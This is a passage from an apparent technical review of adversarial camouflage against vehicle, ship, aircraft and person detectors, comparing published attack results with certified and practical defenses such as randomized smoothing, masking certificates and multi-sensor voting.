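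The last two rows matter most for anyone using a current detector. GLIP, trained on images together with text, and DINO, a newer transformer-based detector, lost some accuracy but still found most of the painted cars. DINO even did slightly better on the painted car than any of the six older detectors did on the car in ordinary paint. Lou and colleagues write that their pattern compromises even the most advanced large-scale vision systems, which overstates a fall from 89.9 to 74.2 percent. However, nobody in this test fitted a pattern to DINO or GLIP, so the result shows only that a pattern made for YOLOv3 transfers poorly to them, possibly because they are so different from YOLOv3.

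### From the simulator to a model car

Lou and colleagues also printed several teams' patterns, stuck them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs of each. Together with the earlier tests, these results show how the same pattern performs when different teams test it. All figures are AP for YOLOv3.

| Pattern | Simulator, Suryanto and colleagues | Simulator, Liang and colleagues | Simulator, Lou and colleagues | Model car, Lou and colleagues |
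|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 90.7% | 90.2% | 52.5% | 91.3% |
| FCA | 76.9% | 52.6% | 49.8% | not tested |
| ACTIVE | 19.5% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| Gradient calibration | not tested | 2.2% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| R-PGA | not tested | not tested | 2.3% | 28.4% |

(A second table in *R-PGA* gives 34.6 percent for ACTIVE and 15.2 percent for gradient calibration in the simulator. Its column labels seem to be in the wrong order.)

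Gradient calibration did better than ACTIVE in both simulator tests that included them, but much worse on the model car. This is partly due to lighting. With gradient calibration's pattern on the model, the detector's AP was 23.5 percent in normal light but 81.5 percent in low light, where the pattern had nearly stopped working. The retest was probably fair to the method, because Jiawei Liang and Siyuan Liang worked on both studies. R-PGA's own pattern, fitted with lighting in mind, also weakened, with AP rising from 2.3 percent in the simulator to 28.4 percent on the model.

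A score close to zero in a simulator is therefore a poor predictor of what the same pattern would do on a vehicle. A model car is also an imperfect test, because at this scale the camera distances of 20 to 50 centimetres correspond to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car, without the haze, dirt or uneven sunlight of a longer view outdoors.

### Camouflage edited into photographs

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a real photograph while leaving the background alone. One version takes its style from the vehicle's immediate surroundings, and the other from something typical of the scene, such as grass or a rooftop. In both, the training rewards a low detection score and penalizes changes to the vehicle's light and dark areas to preserve its shape.

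The tests used 728 aerial pictures of cars from LINZ, a New Zealand collection, and 400 pictures from COCO, where the vehicles include boats and aircraft. The table shows AP averaged over the two versions, and its last column gives the range over three detectors that the generator was not trained against.

| Pictures | Fitted to | Original vehicle | Repainted vehicle | Other detectors, repainted |
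|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINZ | Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 22.9% | 19.3% to 33.7% |
| LINZ | ViTDet | 97.8% | 12.4% | 11.4% to 38.6% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 85.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% to 40.0% |
| COCO | ViTDet | 91.4% | 15.9% | 34.4% to 39.6% |

On the original vehicles, the other detectors had scored at least 95 percent for LINZ and 85 percent for COCO. Patches on the vehicle lowered scores far less. Faster R-CNN still scored 89.2 and 96.5 percent on LINZ against two patch methods.

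These edits transfer better than the simulator patterns did to DINO and GLIP, but the task is easier because each vehicle appears in a single view and the generator makes a new pattern for every picture. A painted pattern has to work from all sides and against any background the vehicle passes. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its material or changes of viewpoint. In a small physical test, they projected the edited pictures onto 3D-printed models, again one view at a time, and the detector's confidence fell clearly.

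It is also unclear how visible the vehicles still were. Multimodal language models, asked whether an aerial picture contained a vehicle, were right 96.3 percent of the time on the originals and about 11 percent on the edited ones. In the human study, participants judged which method's camouflage best matched the reference style, not whether they could spot the vehicle. If some of the cars had become hard for anyone to see, missing them would not show a flaw in the detector, and the limit from the two-photograph argument would begin to apply.

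### The size of the painted region

The simulator studies give camera distances, but the share of the image that a car fills also depends on the lens. The estimates below assume a square image and a car 4.9 metres long and 1.6 metres high, seen from the side. The LINZ images require no assumption about the lens because their scale is known. They are 112 pixels wide at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so each shows an area of 14 by 14 metres, and a car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres covers about 4 percent of it.

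| Set-up | Car in a 224-pixel image | Image share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 5 m, 90-degree lens | 110 by 36 | 7.8% |
| Simulator, 10 m, 90-degree lens | 55 by 18 | 2.0% |
| Simulator, 20 m, 90-degree lens | 27 by 9 | 0.5% |
| Simulator, 10 m, 45-degree lens | 132 by 43 | 11.4% |
| Simulator, 20 m, 45-degree lens | 66 by 22 | 2.9% |
| LINZ, from above | 72 by 29 | 4.1% |

Half of these vehicles take up no more area than the 3 percent benchmark patch, though two of those three are too long to fit inside its 39-pixel square. All but the 132-pixel car would fit inside a 112-pixel square, and PatchCleanser still certified some pictures against patches of that size. Judged by image share alone, certificates would seem to apply to most of these experiments.

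The object share rules that out, though it is lower than the name "full coverage" suggests because the FCA pattern leaves the windows, tires and lights bare. If the wheels and windows make up about 2 of the 6 square metres visible from the side, the pattern covers roughly two thirds of the car. A 3 percent patch covers 17 percent of the near vehicle in the running example.

YOLOv3 had an AP of 12.5 percent against the gradient-calibration pattern when the camera was level with the car, and zero when the camera was at an elevation of 15 degrees or more. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to uncovered features such as tires, which are easier to see from low down.

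In principle, a certificate could be based on a vehicle's wheels and windows, since the attacker does not control them and an empty road does not contain them. Existing methods cannot use these parts because any rectangular mask that covers all the paint on a car also covers its wheels and windows. A net thrown over a military vehicle may also hide them.

### Stronger attacks and untested defenses

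Liang and colleagues tested the same YOLOv3 detector against three patterns. Its AP was 52.6 percent with the 2021 pattern from *FCA*, 32.2 percent with the 2023 pattern from *ACTIVE* and 2.2 percent with their own. A test against only the *FCA* pattern would have made the detector look far more robust than it was. When Chiang and colleagues adapted an attack to two older patch defenses, they likewise found the defenses less robust than earlier tests had suggested. The scores of DINO and GLIP are also results for particular patterns, and a better pattern could lower them.

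A certificate is meant to remove this uncertainty, but none of the five studies appears to have tested a certified defense. Their main results are for undefended detectors. The simulators would suit such a test well because they can also render the clean image that certification requires.

The choice of vehicles also limits the evidence. Military research bodies took part in at least three of the five studies, but the published tests use civilian cars almost exclusively, with an occasional truck, bus, boat or aircraft. Most of the detectors were trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. A detector trained on armoured vehicles might respond quite differently to paint, and a tank has different visual cues from a family car.

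## Evidence from military camouflage

Armies routinely camouflage whole vehicles, but they developed this camouflage to hide vehicles from people. There is little published research on how well it works against automatic recognition. Most of the defense studies concern aircraft, ships or soldiers, and the newest trial on a full-size vehicle used a family car.

### What covers a vehicle and what stays visible

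*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of camouflage. Concealment blends an object into its background, while disruption makes its size, range, speed, heading or type hard to judge. The dazzle paint on warships in the two world wars was disruptive. It made a ship's course, speed and distance harder to estimate without necessarily making the ship harder to see.

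The table gives estimates of how much of a vehicle the common coverings hide in visible light. The actual amount varies because crews fit the coverings differently.

| Covering | Share of the visible surface | What usually remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern paint | Most of it, but not windows, sights, tires or tracks | The whole outline, wheels or tracks, gun, shadow |
| Fitted cover for driving | Most of the hull and turret | Running gear, gun, a softened outline |
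| Cut vegetation | Anything from a few branches to nearly everything | Whatever the branches miss |
| Net over a parked vehicle | All or nearly all | The bulk of the vehicle, sometimes its outline |
| Net on poles | All, plus some of the ground | A mound, tracks leading up to it |

Paint leaves all of the vehicle's edges in place, but covers, branches and nets can break up its outline. A complete net is therefore closer to erasing the vehicle than to repainting it. It also enlarges the attacked region. If a net adds a tenth of the vehicle's width and height on each side, the 112 by 80 pixel vehicle in the running example grows to about 134 by 96 pixels, and its share of the image rises from 17.9 to 25.6 percent.

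*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) points out that a crew cannot quickly cover something as large as a plane with a net, and that a large object under a net may still have a recognizable outline. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (Wise and Plested, 2022) calls traditional camouflage impractical for aircraft and other large mobile equipment. Both papers propose patches, so the researchers had a reason to stress the drawbacks of nets.

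Crews also improvise camouflage. *Camouflaging Vehicles Using Field Expedient Materials, Commercial Hardware Store Materials, Camouflage Nets* describes a 2001 trial that included rubber conveyor belt as well as the materials in the paper's title. The trial used thermal cameras at night, so its measurements don't apply to visible light.

### Aircraft seen from above

Adhikari and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested patches on planes in 850 satellite and aerial pictures. They trained the patches against YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector, and pasted them in digitally, scaled to the size of each plane. For comparison, they also pasted in patches of random noise, which they likened to a camouflage net.

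| Patch | Share of the box around the plane | AP with random noise | AP with fitted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the plane | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the plane | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, next to the plane | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The evaluation treated the detector's results on the unaltered pictures as correct, so its AP without a patch is 100 percent by definition. The large noise patch lowered AP by 47.7 points and the large fitted patch lowered it by 94.4. Covering part of the plane therefore accounted for about half of the large fitted patch's effect, and about a tenth of the small one's.

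The shares in the table understate how much of the plane the patches covered, because a box around a plane also contains a lot of tarmac. If the plane fills a third of its box, the large patch covers 12 percent of the plane and the small one 3 percent. Both are ordinary patch attacks, far from whole-vehicle coverage. In this test, an attacker could hide a plane from a known detector without covering much of it.

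Adhikari and colleagues didn't print a patch or put one on a real aircraft. They expected a printed patch to have a similar effect, but the later experiments on cars give reason to doubt that.

### Warships

Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) targeted ship classification rather than detection. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained one network to tell military ships from civilian ones and a second to generate patterns that would confuse it. The patterns covered only part of each ship. They were very effective against the network they were made for, but in *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Brattli and colleagues found that they worked less well as the image quality of the pattern declined.

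Løkken and colleagues then tried the patterns on other classifiers, using pictures of six frigates. They first filled the same area of each ship with a checkerboard or with pieces of cruise ships. Every classifier still confidently recognized a warship, so unusual paint alone was not enough to fool them.

A pattern fitted to a classifier of frigates and cruise ships caused it to label five of six frigates as civilian. Three other classifiers, trained on 93,000 pictures of a much wider range of ships, didn't mislabel any of the six this way. When the researchers fitted one pattern to four classifiers together, each labeled at least two of the frigates as civilian. They didn't test that pattern on a fifth classifier, although a navy would face classifiers it hadn't fitted the pattern to. Six pictures are also too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

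Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats that attack a harbour or ship, and found a similar gap between hiding a vessel and changing its label. The patches suppressed detection in up to 29 percent of attempts but never made the system classify a boat as harmless. A physical disguise, however, could get past both the camera and a check that radar also detects an object there.

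Paint and disguises don't change how a boat has to move to attack. In simulations based on recorded ship tracks, a check on closing speed flagged 94 to 95 percent of direct attacks made at 15 to 20 knots by boats labelled as recreational. Patch certificates consider only a single photograph, which doesn't show closing speed.

### A full-size car

In the preprint *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in a fitted pattern. They believe theirs is the first measurement of full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle. They had developed the pattern against YOLOv3 on a different car model, so they stretched and cropped it to fit the Peugeot. They then enlarged it with an image-sharpening network and printed it on matte film.

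The test used 394 daytime photographs of the car, with and without the film, taken from the ground at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up. The table shows how often each of six detectors missed the car, and each detector's average precision (AP).

| Detector | Missed, ordinary paint | Missed, wrapped | AP, ordinary paint | AP, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 17.0% | 98.8% | 94.1% |
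| YOLOv8 | 4.7% | 10.5% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| YOLO11 | 4.4% | 7.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| SSD | 14.1% | 12.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 10.4% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| RT-DETR | 0.0% | 2.5% | 99.5% | 98.4% |

Two of the detectors missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one. About a week passed between the two sets of photographs, and the light and camera positions differed. If those differences can lower a miss rate by 3 points, they can probably raise one by as much, so the small increases for YOLO11 and RT-DETR are weak evidence that the pattern affected detection. The increase for YOLOv5 is too large to attribute to those differences.

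The effect was much smaller than in the simulator, where the pattern had raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 28.8 to 59.5 percent and RT-DETR's from 13.1 to 63.3 percent. Di and colleagues attribute the difference to natural light, the detectors' broad training and the changes they made to the pattern. The photographs may also have been easier than the simulated views, since in most cases the detectors rarely missed the plain car. A test at longer range might have shown a larger effect.

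Their results on a scale model are harder to interpret. They call the effect intermediate, but YOLOv5's miss rate fell from 31.6 to 19.8 percent when they added the pattern. The share of its boxes that were correct also fell, from 97.4 to 45.1 percent, so the pattern disturbed the detector without making it miss the car more often.

In another 200 photographs, taken between late afternoon and twilight, YOLOv5 missed only 7.6 percent of the wrapped cars. Di and colleagues think the camera recorded less of the fine pattern in dim light, so the detectors relied on the silhouette, wheels and windows. The film left all of these exposed, so the Peugeot is a better stand-in for a painted vehicle than for a netted one.

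A drone camera captures mostly the roof, which the pattern covers completely. In 26 pictures from above, different detectors labeled the car a snowboard, a cell phone or a bottle. Di and colleagues report no miss rate for these pictures and no figures for the plain car from the same height. YOLOv3 also did poorly on an ordinary car from a steep angle in the simulator tests described earlier, so some of these errors might have occurred without the film.

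### Patterns in military colours

The patterns in most attack studies look nothing like army camouflage. Two studies from June 2026 tried to change that, but both concern people, not vehicles.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses only the colours of an existing camouflage palette. The method scatters 256 points over a square and gives every pixel the colour of the nearest point, which produces a pattern of angular splinters. A computer then moves the points, without changing the colours, until the detector YOLOv10 gives a lower confidence score for the presence of a person.

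In computer-generated pictures of people wearing the pattern, the detector's AP was 59 to 70 percent with randomly placed points and 26 to 29 percent with fitted ones, depending on the palette. The random patterns used the same colours and covered the same clothes, so the difference comes from the arrangement of the splinters. These scores aren't directly comparable with the AP figures for cars because they average over several overlap requirements, most of them stricter than the one used for cars.

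Full coverage alone lowered AP only slightly. The researchers also fitted patterns as squares pasted onto photographs of people, then tested them on new backgrounds as patterns covering all the clothes. These lowered AP from 86–89 percent to 79–81 percent, while patterns fitted as clothing from the start lowered it to 38–51 percent on the same backgrounds.

The effect also depended on the colours. Changing the palette while keeping the splinters in place removed nearly all of it, and changing a single colour raised AP by up to about 17 points. Paint on a vehicle fades and collects mud, which could weaken a fitted pattern in the same way, but nobody has printed or weathered these patterns yet.

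Yan, Liu and colleagues (*VFACamou*, 2026) designed clothing to hide people from drones. Their method steers the pattern's colours towards common military schemes, such as jungle green and desert yellow, and fits the pattern over many poses, distances and lighting conditions. In digital tests, a pattern fitted to Faster R-CNN made that detector miss the person 93.0 percent of the time. For detectors the researchers had not used for fitting, the rate was 66.1 percent for YOLOv8, 56.3 percent for YOLOv9 and 40.3 percent for YOLOv3.

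The paper doesn't report how often the detectors missed people in ordinary clothes. This hardly matters for Faster R-CNN, which missed people wearing one of the older patterns only 2.7 percent of the time, so the pictures can't have been very difficult for it. SSD missed people in every older pattern at least 31 percent of the time, so some of its 78.4 percent miss rate for the new pattern may have little to do with the pattern.

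The simulated camera stood only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the fitting covered a distant or low-flying drone but not one overhead. Yan and colleagues also printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and used a drone to film a person wearing them. They found that the pattern still worked on five detectors, but again they did not compare it with ordinary clothes. They also aim to fool human observers, but for this they measured only how closely the colours matched the background.

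### What happens in the field

The best-known improvised covers from the war in Ukraine are car tires laid on aircraft. In September 2023, satellite images showed them on top of Russian bombers at Engels air base. A NATO official told CNN that they were probably there to protect the planes from drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a different explanation at a public event, saying that many computer vision models have trouble recognizing a plane with tires on its wings.

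Neither explanation came from the people who put the tires there or included a count of planes that a drone or missile had missed. Moore's explanation is plausible because, in the TNO study, random noise over 4 percent of the box around a plane cut YOLOv2's AP by almost half. But tires look different from coloured noise, and a missile that compares its camera image with a stored picture of the target may not work like YOLOv2.

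Even with a count of misses, it would be hard to tell how many were due to the covering. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, trained YOLOv3 on videos of nine military and civilian vehicles. In visible light, at distances of 1 to 4 kilometres and with no attack, its AP was 93 percent for a T-72 tank and 95 percent for a self-propelled gun. It was 52 percent for a pickup truck and 7 percent for an armoured tractor towing a howitzer. The detector had trained on frames from the same videos, which should have made the test easier. Someone who saw only the result for the tractor might well have credited its camouflage. (The attack in the study altered the camera's image by a faint overlay, so it doesn't measure the effect of paint or nets.)

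Conventional camouflage has long been tested on human observers, but the results are of limited use here. In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues asked 23 Czech military students to find mortars, decoys and a vehicle under a net at the edge of a wood, about 230 metres away. Students could still find the vehicle with ordinary binoculars, though the trial took place in February, when there was little foliage to help conceal it. Vitoul and colleagues write that image recognition can easily defeat traditional camouflage that hasn't been adapted to it, but they didn't test any image recognition software.

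Designers also still rely on human judgement. In *Mapping Parameter Space Using Human Detection Metrics*, a master's thesis at Delft, Duijnhouwer (2026) uses searches by human observers to improve camouflage patterns. A pattern that human observers fail to find is not guaranteed to work against a detector, which may use cues that people ignore.

Better data would help, but Hwang and Ma (2026), in *Military camouflaged object detection with deep learning using dataset development and combination*, report that there is little research on detecting camouflaged military objects and that pictures are even scarcer than in civilian work. Armies also rarely publish how well their recognition systems perform, so it is unclear how far any of these results apply to the systems in use.

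## Guarantees that could apply to a whole-vehicle pattern

The trials of painted cars, ships and clothing all tested particular patterns, and a detector that withstands those may fail against a new one. A patch certificate cannot rule out such a failure, because an attacker who controls every pixel of the vehicle can replace it with a picture of empty road. Other proofs limit the attacker by assuming that each pixel changes only a little, that the paint comes from a realistic set, or that the attacker cannot reach some of the sensors. A weaker kind of proof guarantees only that the detector will raise an alarm when it fails to give the right answer.

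### Small changes to every pixel

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier against faint changes anywhere in the image. The defense makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. When the noise is much larger than the difference between two pictures, their noisy copies are hard to tell apart, so the votes for both must be nearly the same.

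The proof measures a change by its L2 length: square the change in every colour value, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and that a share q of the noisy copies, more than half, get the answer "vehicle". Then no change with an L2 length below

σ Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share q of the area to its left. For q = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 1.16.

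This proof allows a pattern to cover the whole vehicle if the pattern is faint enough. The near vehicle in the running example has 8,960 pixels and 26,880 colour values. If new paint changes each value by 0.3, the L2 length of the change is 0.3 × √26,880, or about 49. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified 49 percent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12 percent at a radius of 3. If the change is spread evenly over the vehicle, a radius of 3 allows each colour value to change by 0.018, which is less than five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and slightly faded paint could change the values by that much.

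More noise would enlarge the radius, but not nearly enough. The defender can only estimate q from a sample. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident only that q is at least 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.8σ. A radius of 49 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 13, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Distance helps because a vehicle farther away has fewer pixels to change. At three times the distance, the same repainting has a length of about 16. The length drops below 3 only when the vehicle covers no more than 33 pixels, and a vehicle that small is hard to recognize in any paint.

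The two-photograph argument applies here as well. If the vehicle differs from the road behind it by an average of 0.3 per colour value, the picture of the empty road is also about 49 away. A certificate with a slightly larger radius would require the model to detect a vehicle in the picture of the empty road. Army paint is meant to resemble the background, so this problem would arise at a smaller radius for a military vehicle.

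### A limited family of paint schemes

In a simulator, an experimenter can describe the paint directly. Let a be a list of numbers that sets the colours and their layout, and let G(a) be the picture the renderer makes from it. A certificate then has to show that

D(G(a)) = "vehicle" for every a in the permitted set.

If no permitted paint makes the vehicle match the road behind it, the two-photograph argument does not apply, even though the pattern covers the whole vehicle.

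Describing the paint this way also gives the same repainting a much smaller L2 length. The table shows that length for a change of 0.3 in every value the painter controls.

| What the painter can choose | Values | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| One colour for the vehicle | 3 | 0.5 |
| Five colours in a fixed layout | 15 | 1.2 |
| A colour for each of 500 patches | 1,500 | 11.6 |
| A colour for each pixel | 26,880 | 49.2 |

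With noise of 0.5, smoothing could barely certify the five-colour scheme if the model gave the right answer for 99 percent of randomly recoloured vehicles. But the defense would have to recolour the vehicle before each vote, which is possible in a simulator. A system in the field has only a photograph, so it would first have to locate the vehicle, which is the detector's job. Smoothing is easier to apply to overall brightness, because the defense can brighten or darken any photograph regardless of what is in it.

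If the set of paint schemes is small enough, the experimenter can test them all. A vehicle with four panels and five available colours has 625 schemes, and an undefended transformer that processes about 190 pictures per second checks them in just over three seconds. Testing every scheme gives a complete proof for that scene and viewpoint. With 20 panels there are about 10¹⁴ schemes, and the same check takes around 16,000 years.

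Larger sets need bounds, such as the intervals that Chiang and colleagues propagated through a network. These intervals can be narrower for paint than for a patch. For example, if the available paints reflect between 5 and 60 percent of the light, each pixel on a side that receives a fifth of full sunlight lies between 0.01 and 0.12. This interval excludes the 0.5 brightness of a sunlit road. In full sun, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.60 and includes that brightness.

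Narrower intervals tighten the bounds, but Chiang and colleagues doubted that their method would scale to ImageNet. Intervals also treat each pixel separately, so they include many images that no paint pattern could produce.

A small family of patterns can still contain strong attacks. The splinter patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* have only 512 adjustable numbers, the coordinates of their 256 points, but they cut a detector's score by more than half. A certificate over the whole family would therefore fail for many of the test pictures.

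Such patterns are also difficult to bound. Each pixel mixes the palette colours with weights proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the pixel's distance to a point and τ is a thousandth of the pattern's width. If a pixel's nearest point is closer than the next by 0.005 of the width, the nearest point's colour has 99.3 percent of the weight between the two. If that point moves away by 0.01 of the width, which is less than three pixels in the 256-pixel pattern, its weight falls to 0.7 percent. An interval that allows for small movements of all the points therefore soon includes most of the palette at many pixels.

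Any proof of this kind also depends on how well the renderer imitates real paint. The pattern from *FCA* lost most of its effect when another team moved it to a renderer with reflections, and a certificate from the first renderer would not have covered pictures from the second. Ordinary smoothing could add a safety margin around each rendered picture, but an average difference from the photograph of two steps in 255 per colour value would use up a radius of 3.

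For paint, the defender has to state at least the range of reflectance, the gloss, the lighting and the parts that stay bare. Mud and wear change the reflectance and gloss. For a net, the defender has to state much more, because a net changes the vehicle's shape, moves in the wind and may cover the wheels. If the permitted set includes a net that hides every sign of the vehicle, the two-photograph argument applies again.

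### An alarm instead of an answer

PatchCleanser must return the correct label under attack, while Minority Reports, an earlier masking defense, only has to detect the attack. In its simplest form, Minority Reports classifies the image once unmasked and once under each mask, and raises an alarm unless all the labels agree.

The proof needs only one round of masks. Suppose the clean picture gets the label "vehicle" under every mask, and an attacker adds a patch that changes the unmasked label to "boat". One of the masks covers the patch, and with that mask applied, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so it still gets the label "vehicle". This differs from the unmasked label, "boat", and the disagreement triggers the alarm.

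With 36 masks, certification therefore takes 36 masked classifications instead of PatchCleanser's 666. For a 32-pixel patch, the classifier has to classify pictures with 8.2 percent of the area hidden instead of up to 16.3 percent. In the PatchCleanser experiments, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3 percent of ImageNet pictures against a 2 percent patch, while PatchCleanser certified about 60 percent. These percentages measure different guarantees, because an attacker can force Minority Reports to raise an alarm every time. The 74.3 percent figure also comes with lower clean accuracy. When both defenses had a clean accuracy of about 84 percent, both certified about 60 percent.

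*Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach* (Huang, 2023) applies the one-round rule to vision transformers under the name PatchCensor. It hides blocks of the transformer's tokens without changing the model. Huang tested it on patches of up to 25 percent of the image, the largest being the same 112-pixel square for which PatchCleanser certified 20.5 percent. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet and on German road signs, with and without extra training on pictures with missing blocks.

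| Patch, share of image | ImageNet | ImageNet, extra training | Road signs | Road signs, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67.2% | 69.4% | 40.9% | 70.3% |
| 8.2% | 56.4% | 60.5% | 18.4% | 49.3% |
| 25% | 37.1% | 45.6% | 6.7% | 28.3% |

Without a patch or a mask, the model recognized 97.4 percent of the road signs and 81.8 percent of the ImageNet pictures, yet the signs lost their certificates much faster. Huang attributes this to the sign filling most of its picture, so that a mask usually removes part of the sign. The model also has little background to use instead. A military classifier that must distinguish similar vehicles in close-up pictures might behave more like the sign classifier.

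At the patch size used for the 37.1 percent figure, PatchCensor would also have raised an alarm on 60.9 percent of the clean ImageNet pictures, because only 39.1 percent got the same answer under every mask.

The near vehicle can overlap eight columns and six rows of 16-pixel tokens, so one of PatchCensor's masks would hide a block of 128 by 96 pixels containing the whole vehicle. If the model predicts "field" under that mask, an ordinary vehicle triggers an alarm because the predictions disagree. A pattern that makes the model predict "field" even without a mask can make all the predictions agree, and the defense would then accept "field" without an alarm.

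Huang describes a real example of this kind of failure. For a clean picture of a mud turtle, 69 votes went to "mud turtle" and 53 to "terrapin", enough disagreement to raise an alarm. After the attack, all 122 votes went to "terrapin", and PatchCensor marked the wrong answer as verified. Its guarantee covers only clean pictures that get a unanimous correct answer. Huang therefore treats certified accuracy as a statistical estimate of how often a deployed system will be safe, and this estimate holds only if the pictures in use resemble the test set.

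*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to pictures on which some masked answers are wrong. Its defense, HiCert, also raises an alarm if the model's confidence under any mask is low. It can therefore certify a clean picture if every wrong masked answer has low confidence. A patch that changes the model's label then causes an alarm, because the mask that covers the patch gives either the right label, which contradicts the attacker's label, or a wrong label with low confidence.

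The table shows the results for a 2 percent patch on ImageNet, where the undefended model had a clean accuracy of 82.5 percent. The last column gives the share of all pictures that were certified, were classified correctly, and did not set off an alarm.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Alarms on correctly classified clean pictures | Certified, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers agree | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
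| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

HiCert certifies more pictures by raising more alarms, but it can certify fewer without one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always raises an alarm would certify everything. They argue that safety should come first in critical systems, and the extra alarms did stop attacks. With patches up to 96 pixels wide, an actual attack got past the simpler rule on more than a quarter of the ImageNet pictures, but past HiCert on fewer than a fifth.

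One example used to illustrate masking is a picture of a military aircraft that someone might patch with paint. The proof applies as long as the paint stays inside a region of the declared size. If that region covers the whole aircraft, a defense that certifies the picture must give a wrong answer or raise an alarm on the matching picture without the aircraft.

An alarm is more useful where someone can check it. A guard at a gate can look at every vehicle the system flags, but when a drone is searching hundreds of square kilometres, there may be nobody to send.

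### Several sensors

Paint that fools a camera may have little effect on a radar. Suppose a system uses a camera, a radar and a thermal camera, and reports a vehicle when at least two of them detect it. If a pattern affects only the camera, the system still reports every vehicle that both the radar and the thermal camera detect. For example, if the radar detects 90 of 100 vehicles and the thermal camera detects 85, they must have at least 75 in common, so the system reports at least 75 regardless of the camera's output.

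This guarantee holds even when paint covers the entire vehicle. The two-photograph argument no longer applies, because the occupied and empty roads differ in the radar and thermal data, which the attacker cannot change.

The camera contributes nothing to the guarantee, though. If the defender knows that only the camera is at risk, a simpler rule is to report a vehicle whenever the radar or the thermal camera detects one. This rule finds at least 90 of the 100, but it also includes both sensors' false alarms. The camera is still useful when nobody is attacking it, and for identifying what the other sensors have found.

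Many systems feed all the sensor data into one network instead of counting votes. Such a network may rely so heavily on the camera that a pattern overrides the radar. The masking proofs can be used to check for this by switching off sensors instead of masking image regions. The alarm rule requires the network to give the right answer with any one of the three sensors switched off. Double masking also requires the right answer with any two switched off, leaving one sensor on its own, for a total of six checks per scene. The proof holds even if the defender doesn't know which sensor the attacker controls.

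This guarantee holds only if the pattern affects just one sensor, because an attacker who fools two of the three controls the vote. A net can hide heat as well as colour, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* cites earlier work on clothing made with aerogel, an insulating material, that fools thermal detectors even when the wearer moves. Reifschneider's disguised boats could get past both camera and radar.

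The other sensors must also provide enough information for the prediction being certified. Radar can show that a large metal object is on the road, but Shaya's networks usually named the wrong vehicle type in new places. A multi-sensor certificate for vehicle type would have the same weakness.

### Adversarial training and patch removal

Most practical defenses have no proof of robustness. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set so that the model's predictions stay correct despite the pattern. Patch removal is meant to find the patch and erase it before the detector runs.

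*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses using 94 types of patch made with 13 attack methods. All the tests were on detecting people. The table shows average precision (AP) for some of the defenses across 11 detectors. The last column gives the lowest score in the comparison.

| Defense | Method | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
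| None | | 30.7% | not given |
| NutNet | Removes areas unlike ordinary pictures | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Segments the patch and removes it | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| Local gradient smoothing | Dampens abrupt changes | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | Adversarial training to detect patches | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Segments the patch and removes it | 60.9% | 20.6% |

These defenses help a great deal against the tested patches. But NutNet's 55.8 percent is the worst result among the attacks tried, so its true worst case is the same or lower.

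Defenses can score much lower against patterns that are new to them. Against AdvCloak, SAC's AP was 4.2 percent. It rose to 71.3 percent after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection of patches, which didn't include AdvCloak. The same retraining raised Ad-YOLO's AP only from 18.3 to 22.4 percent. More varied training data can therefore help against unseen patterns, but it is hard to predict how much.

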